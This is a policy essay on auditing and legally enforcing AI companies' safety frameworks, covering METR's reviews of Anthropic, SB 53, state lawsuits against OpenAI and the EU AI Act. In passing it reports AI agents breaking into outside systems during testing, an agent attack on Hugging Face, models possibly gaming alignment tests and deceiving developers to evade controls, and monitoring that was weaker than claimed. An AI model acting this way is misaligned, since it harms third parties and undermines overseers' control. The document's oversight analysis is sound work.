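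Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Cotra's objection is strongest for thresholds and weakest for dates, sign-offs and safeguards, which an auditor could usefully check now.

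### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's repeated reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 are the fullest public example of an outsider checking an AI company's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in eight numbered claims that there was a low risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An auditor could test some parts of this argument, such as whether monitoring stops a harmful action inside the company, but nobody could mark "Threat modeling is sufficient" as simply true or false.

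Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not change any of its conclusions.

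Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, the outside evaluators thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had taken on the work before Anthropic promised outside evaluators wider access, and they expected different terms in future.

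METR had much wider access for its next review, including a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is the nearest any outside review has come to finding that models had crossed a framework's threshold.

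The wider access came with tighter limits on what the public could read. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. But METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, and other experts cannot help interpret it without seeing it.

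### Did the reviews change anything?

There are a few signs that the frameworks changed what firms do. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this. METR (2026) published an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company called this risk "low" and expressed less confidence than before. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, though Anthropic's models had also become more capable.

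A clearer example came from the preparation for an outside review. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test sessions and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. While assembling records for METR in August, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no further case as serious. It might eventually have found the fourth case without the review.

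Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. These competitors accepted the same reviewer, which makes it possible to compare them.

METR reviews whether a company's conclusion about risk is justified. Homewood and colleagues instead describe compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether the company did what its framework required. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had both committed to commissioning compliance reviews by May 2025, but no outside firm appears to have published one. This gap is notable because compliance is usually easier to assess than whether a conclusion about risk is justified.

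### Four levels of assurance

The most detailed proposal for frontier AI audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes such audits. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators could use a company's models only as ordinary customers do. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

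| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Yes |
| 2, moderate | At least several months | Part of the models' inner workings, training and test logs, unredacted safety documents, and staff from several teams | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, and any area of concern | Not yet |
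| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough of the company's systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

Auditors at the lower two levels rely partly on what the company provides, so they can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, level 2 for those closest to the leading edge. They count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits at level 1. METR's wider access a year later looks closer to level 2, although Anthropic decided what METR could publish.

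They also want auditors to examine the whole company instead of its best-known product. The OpenAI model that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 was a research model, so an audit of OpenAI's released products would have missed it. A large training run that the company has not mentioned will show up in its computing records.

Audits also go out of date. METR's November review applied to models from 15 July, nearly four months earlier. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and treating the finding as expired when one of them stops being true. Between full audits, automated checks would detect changes.

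Homewood and colleagues also describe cheaper options. In their minimalist version, a large accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes. The company announces that a review took place, and the findings do not delay any release. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists review the company together every year, with access to staff and systems. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

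The public would learn almost nothing from a minimalist audit, yet a company could advertise it much as websites displayed TRUSTe's seal. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment must engage an auditor by 31 December 2026, and the deadlines they agreed to do not rule out such an audit.

### Applying the Gujarat design to AI

These proposals cover what auditors should see in much more detail than who should choose them. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, and for a public-interest body that could strike off bad auditors. Under most of these measures, an AI company would still pick its own auditor, as the plants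 in Gujarat did before the reform.

In a closer copy of the experiment, AI companies would pay into a common fund, a public body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat part of the auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues note that assignments should last longer than a year when an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as is surely the case with AI companies.

The rechecks would also need adapting. If colleges repeat one reading in five, an auditor who invents one reading at each of ten plants has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of having at least one checked. With six companies and one audit each a year, rechecking a fifth of the audits would mean about one recheck a year, too few to deter anyone. Repeating a random fifth of the tests within every audit would work better.

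Nobody has tried randomly assigning auditors to AI companies. This would require enough competent auditors, since it would make little difference if only two organisations could do the work.

### Secrecy

Companies can object that every auditor is another place secrets may leak from. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. Attackers stole an access key for public AI models in March, and in May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses.

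Other industries have ways to limit the risk of leaks from audits. A company can have auditors read its most sensitive documents on site, log every file they open, and divide access so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic already lets outsiders certify its information security. The risk of leaks is a poor reason to refuse auditors access, though it does justify such controls.

Secrecy about the results is harder to deal with. Readers who trust an auditor need little more than its word that a test took place on 3 May, but other researchers need the evidence to check its judgement that a threshold was probably not crossed. Cotra thinks that safety standards cannot develop while people have to rely on opaque judgement. Anthropic's redactions removed the kind of evidence needed to check such judgements. Publishing it after a year might be a workable compromise, since much of it would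 no longer help a competitor.

### Too few independent auditors

Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm and found that none had all the necessary skills. Large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and handle confidential information but have little expertise in frontier AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have that expertise but are small and had never done a compliance review. Using both together would combine their skills, but it costs more and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

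In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

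The bank comparison fails because a bank cannot tell its regulator to leave. But METR's published conclusions weaken the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. Gujarat's auditors reported what their clients wanted, whereas METR has said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that a warning threshold may have been crossed. The better criticism is that nobody rechecks METR's work and that Anthropic could end the arrangement after an unwelcome review.

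Staff from METR and the evaluator Apollo Research contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, and both organizations could carry out the audits it proposes. Their stake in auditing doesn't make the proposals wrong, but it is a reason to let somebody else set the auditors' rules and fees.

### Audits that check paperwork

An auditor may confirm that a company has the right documents without finding out whether it is any safer. Outside certification of Responsible Care had no discernible effect on pollution or accidents, and auditors under the Digital Services Act have measured the same obligation in different ways. AI frameworks are prone to the same problem, because a reviewer can easily conclude that a company has kept a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list every commitment too vague to check, and that companies replace optional wording with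 rules of the form "if this happens, we will do that".

A company that expects an audit also has a reason to make its framework vaguer. Platforms cut their commitments under the EU's disinformation code shortly before auditors were due to start checking them, and AI companies could do the same. The auditor should therefore check the company against every version of its framework that applied during the year and publish a list of the changes. If a company narrowed a security rule just before it had to meet it, as Anthropic did in May 2025, the audit report would then include that change alongside the finding that the company had complied.

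## Laws and contracts that make safety promises enforceable

An outside auditor can find that an AI company broke its own safety framework but cannot punish the company. Enforcement requires a law or contract that gives somebody the right to act on the broken promise. The table lists the main ways to enforce these promises.

| Route | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Used so far? |
|---|---|---|---|
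| US federal deception law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Usually an order first, then fines for breaking the order | Often on privacy, apparently never on an AI safety framework |
| State consumer law | State attorneys general | $2,500 per violation in California, up to $10,000 in Florida | Both states sued OpenAI in 2026 |
| Securities law | Investors and the US securities regulator | Investors' losses, and fines | On other safety claims, apparently not on AI frameworks |
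| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general only | Up to $1 million per violation | No known case |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining power since August 2026, no known fine |
| Contract with arbitration | The other parties to the contract | Whatever the arbitrators order | Twice in the clothing industry, apparently never on AI safety |

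### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law doesn't generally require companies to make safety promises to their customers. If a company makes one and breaks it, the FTC can treat the promise as deceptive. The agency has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that it mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to lie.

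The FTC has brought cases over misleading privacy claims since 1998, when the web-hosting company GeoCities settled charges that it had misrepresented how it used its members' data. In a first case, the company usually accepts an order, often for 20 years, and is fined only if it breaks that order. Facebook accepted one in 2012, after the FTC accused it of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking an order from the year before.

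The FTC's approach has produced large fines, but mostly for second offences. It also fits frontier safety frameworks imperfectly, because most of the risk these frameworks address falls on people who never bought the product. A company could argue that no customer chose its chatbot because of a promise about how it tests unreleased models.

California is now testing that argument under its own law. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in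 secure environments under constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, a company's public assurances about testing will be enforceable in California even where no AI law covers them.

The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000. If the court counted each of, say, a million misled customers, the total would be $5 billion. In an earlier California case, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants because judges counted individual misleading communications as violations.

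The court orders that Bonta wants may matter more than the money, since they would bind OpenAI to specific changes. The investigation has also already produced information, as Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged the 80 incidents to investigators after disclosing only 27 publicly. The two totals may use different definitions, and some of the unpublished incidents may have been minor. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also claims OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations.

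Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT, including to children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The case rests partly on the state's deceptive practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). Because the case concerns a product on sale, it should be easier than in California to show that the alleged deception mattered to customers.

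### Investors as enforcers

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, public investors gained the right to sue over its statements. Those who bought shares in the offering can claim their losses if the registration document contained a materially false statement, without proving that Anthropic intended to mislead them. Investors who sue over later statements must prove that the company knew a claim was false, or was reckless about it, and that they lost money as a result. Google, Meta and Microsoft have faced this second kind of claim for years.

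The closest precedent comes from mining. In 2019 a dam belonging to the Brazilian company Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Vale of misleading investors about the dam's safety, partly through its sustainability reports, and in 2023 Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million.

Securities law compensates investors for a fall in the share price, though, and breaking a safety promise may not cause one. A company that skips a test and launches a successful product may see its shares rise. Jiang and colleagues found no significant market reaction when companies missed their climate targets, so shareholders would have had little loss to claim. Investors are therefore likely to sue after a disaster, when the public has already been harmed.

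### Why vague wording defeats both kinds of claim

In 2017 a federal appeals court in California dismissed shareholders' claim against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaching the ethics code that the company promoted. The court treated the code as a set of aspirations rather than a statement that everyone obeyed it, so the code could not be false and therefore could not mislead.

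The same reasoning would protect much of what AI companies write. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" leaves the company to judge whether it has done so, while a promise to repeat a test every six months is clearly broken if the company misses a test. Consumer and securities law therefore give companies a perverse incentive to be vague, because the company with the most precise framework takes on the most liability. California's SB 53 limits this incentive a little by requiring large developers to write a framework and specifying the subjects it must cover.

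### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stronger bill, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. They must:

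- publish a framework that covers ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, security of model weights and the use of outside assessors, and comply with it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments no later than the day they release a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of risks from using models internally
- refrain from materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with the framework

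SB 53 sets a deadline for publishing risk assessments, which the Seoul commitments did not. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, critics could not point to a missed date. The same delay would now break the law if the model was large enough. Google could still argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation, which SB 53 exempts, but that would be hard to defend for a model open to every user of its chatbot.

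SB 53 also bars developers from silencing or punishing staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

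To answer opponents, lawmakers also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the new threshold. If delaying a launch by a month would cost that company 1% of its revenue, or $5 million, paying the penalty for a single violation would be cheaper than complying.

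### The first alleged breach

The Midas Project's accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was also the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53, which had just made frameworks binding. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. OpenAI's reading of its own ambiguous rule depended on the model being unable to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had no definitive test for this ability and relied on substitute measures.

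The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case has followed. This may mean the state accepted OpenAI's reading, or that it considered an ambiguous sentence a poor basis for a first case. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, said SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a voluntary plan of their choice and be honest about it.

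Bonta's November lawsuit invokes unfair competition and public nuisance law, and the penalties Xinhua lists come from the unfair competition law. SB 53 provides for fines but not for orders to change how a company tests its models, which may be why he chose the older laws. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the state is still monitoring whether the AI industry complies with California's laws.

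### A cyberattack that companies need not report

Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the intrusion at Hugging Face may not have been reportable. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The intrusion was serious, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the incident demonstrates a materially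 higher risk of catastrophe. It is uncertain whether the agents deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish their task.

Arnold and Llerena point out that officials would often need a report to find out whether an incident meets these conditions. They also note that if a law requires companies to share risk assessments but sets no minimum for them, companies have an incentive to assess less so that they have less to share. SB 53's rule on internal use has this weakness, since it requires summaries of "any assessment" without specifying how thorough the assessments must be.

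OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had opposed an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, and it did not support SB 53 until he had signed it.

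### May a company weaken its own framework?

In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The law allows a company to change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The table shows how the wording of SB 53 applies to several ways of weakening a framework.

| What the company does | Lawful under SB 53? |
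|---|---|
| Drops a commitment and publishes the new text with its reasons | Yes |
| Drops a commitment and tells nobody | No |
| Breaks a rule on Monday and deletes it on Friday | No, because the rule applied on Monday |
| Removes its thresholds for dangerous abilities altogether | No, because thresholds are a required subject |
| Raises the thresholds so far that no model will reach them | Probably, if it describes them honestly |
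| Changes a rule, releases a model the next day and publishes the change four weeks later | Unclear |

On this reading, Anthropic's change was lawful because it published and explained the new policy. The last case in the table is unclear because SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish a change but doesn't specify which version applies in the meantime. The attorney general could argue that an unpublished text can't replace a published one. In the report that accompanies the model, the company would also have to describe how it had followed its framework, and hiding the change there could be misleading.

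SB 53 protects the public from secret changes to a framework and from excuses written after a breach, but not from a company that openly weakens its rules.

OpenAI may have further preserved its freedom to depart from its safety commitments by writing a separate Frontier Governance Framework for regulators. If only that document counts as its framework under SB 53, breaking the more ambitious Preparedness Framework would no longer violate the law's requirement that OpenAI follow its own framework. The state could still pursue OpenAI for false statements about managing catastrophic risk, and a court might treat both documents as one framework.

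### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them less time than SB 53 to report incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet.

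A shorter deadline does not help if an incident is not reportable. Arnold and Llerena found that the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define reportable incidents exactly as SB 53 does, so another attack like the one on Hugging Face might not be reportable under any of the three laws.

California has begun to regulate the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organisations. AB 1405 requires a register of auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from checking the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law. The registration rule would probably cover reviews of whether a developer follows its own framework. Nine days later, LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported an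 order that revives parts of the vetoed bill. The two auditing laws could make audits more reliable, but neither SB 53 nor AB 1405 requires a developer to commission one.

### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on developers of general-purpose AI models. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its safety chapter applies to models presumed to carry systemic risk, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold.

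About 25 companies signed the code at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the law, and the Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission may also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

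Weakening a framework is riskier under the EU's rules. Signatories to the code must send the Commission's AI Office their framework and any updates. The duty to reduce serious risks comes from the AI Act itself, so a company can't escape it by rewriting its framework, and a much weaker framework could be used as evidence against the company. The code also asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model within five days, whether or not anyone is injured. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit that rule more easily than California's, although it is less certain whether the rule covers unreleased test models.

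The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began. It can also demand information, evaluate models and order a company to withdraw one. It does not appear to have fined anyone in the four months since, which is unsurprising given that its first fine under the Digital Services Act came more than two years after the largest platforms' obligations began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

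### The Bangladesh factory accord

A contract can also make a promise enforceable, without any new law. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Brands had been paying for factory audits for years, and auditors had inspected factories in that building.

Within weeks, European clothing brands and two global trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They disclosed their supplier factories, paid for independent inspections, accepted publication of the results and had to help make repairs affordable. They also had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and then ask a national court to enforce the award.

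Inspectors covered more than 1,600 factories. By 2018 owners had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections, and the Accord had barred roughly 100 factories from supplying its members.

In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands, whose names remained confidential, for failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. The arbitrators decided in 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within a few months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. There were only two cases in five years, but they showed brands that unions would use the clause and that arbitrators would accept it.

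Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, partly because they feared lawsuits at home. The Alliance also inspected factories, published results and dropped suppliers that failed to improve. But unions were not parties to it and could not take a brand to arbitration for failing to support repairs.

The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of repairs when it closed at the end of 2018. On that measure, the scheme without union enforcement did at least as well as the one with it, though the two used different lists of factories and calculated their own progress. The economist Laura Boudreau ran an experiment at 84 Alliance factories and found that the Alliance's pressure on suppliers to run proper safety committees improved compliance and modestly improved safety. So the evidence that inspections and the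 threat of lost orders changed factories is stronger than the evidence that arbitration did.

Binding terms probably mattered more for how long the brands stayed involved. The Alliance closed after five years, while the Accord's members signed successor agreements that kept arbitration and later extended the model to Pakistan. Both schemes began under intense public pressure, and neither had a comparison group of factories outside all such programmes.

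### Could AI companies sign something similar?

An accord on AI would need a party willing to enforce it. In Bangladesh, unions represented the workers whose lives were at risk. An AI company's business customers mostly want better models and would seldom sue over a risk to strangers.

Governments are large customers and could write safety duties into their contracts, but the Pentagon has bargained for fewer restrictions on use. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a contract can also weaken a safety rule. Employees are a more promising party for companies to contract with. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. A body representing employees could hold the right to start arbitration, if companies agreed to it.

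Companies could also sign contracts with each other. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* reports that state lawmakers, including SB 53's author Scott Wiener, have urged them to agree on a pact. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 could be a starting point if its signatories added an arbitration clause.

Competition law would restrict what AI companies could include in a pact. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would produce unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was a danger. An agreement among AI companies to delay their models would face the same objection, because it would limit what rivals sell.

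Agreements to use common tests, share incident reports or pay for joint audits carry much less antitrust risk, since the companies would still compete on their products. Under the Accord, brands shared inspectors but kept competing on clothes and prices. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, though a favourable answer would not stop a private lawsuit. A shared pause would probably need an antitrust exemption from Congress.

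### Congress and the states

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed one of the strictest bills, which would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. A company's own framework would matter less under the bill because the government would see the test results directly.

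In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates judged it weaker than the main bill under consideration. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was not precise enough.

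Congress has been divided for longer over whether a federal law should override state AI laws than over the details of testing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be costly and contradictory. This is a fair concern, but so far New York and Illinois have largely copied California's rules.

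OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws eventually become the national standard. SB 53 is designed to allow for this. It lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting if the state approves that rule, and it does not apply where federal law overrides it. The risk is that Congress could cancel state laws before creating duties of its own, which would make the frameworks voluntary again, backed only by consumer and securities law.

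### The case for keeping frameworks voluntary

Laws can lock in rules based on science that turns out to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave people exposed. A law written in 2023 might have required companies to test for persuasion, which OpenAI later dropped, and omitted how models behave inside their own test environments, where the incidents of 2026 began. OpenAI rewrote its training rules within weeks of those incidents, faster than a legislature could have.

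AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favors compulsory transparency over prescriptive rules because the technology changes so quickly. That is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requiring companies to follow their own. SB 53 follows the same logic, since a developer can rewrite its framework whenever the science changes.

A more serious worry is that companies will promise less once breaking a promise costs money. Platforms dropped nearly a third of their measures under the EU's disinformation code before audits began, and OpenAI now has one document for regulators and a separate, more ambitious one. If SB 53 leads companies to publish only what they are certain to achieve, readers will no longer learn about their more ambitious goals.

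If enforcement leads companies to promise less, how much the public loses depends on whether they would have kept the stronger promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when competition made it look too expensive, without any legal pressure to do so. The EU's arrangement reduces the problem because the basic duty applies whatever a company's document says, so a company gains less by promising little. A state could copy this by setting a few basic requirements, such as a minimum testing period and a duty to report every escape from a test environment, and leaving companies free to promise more.
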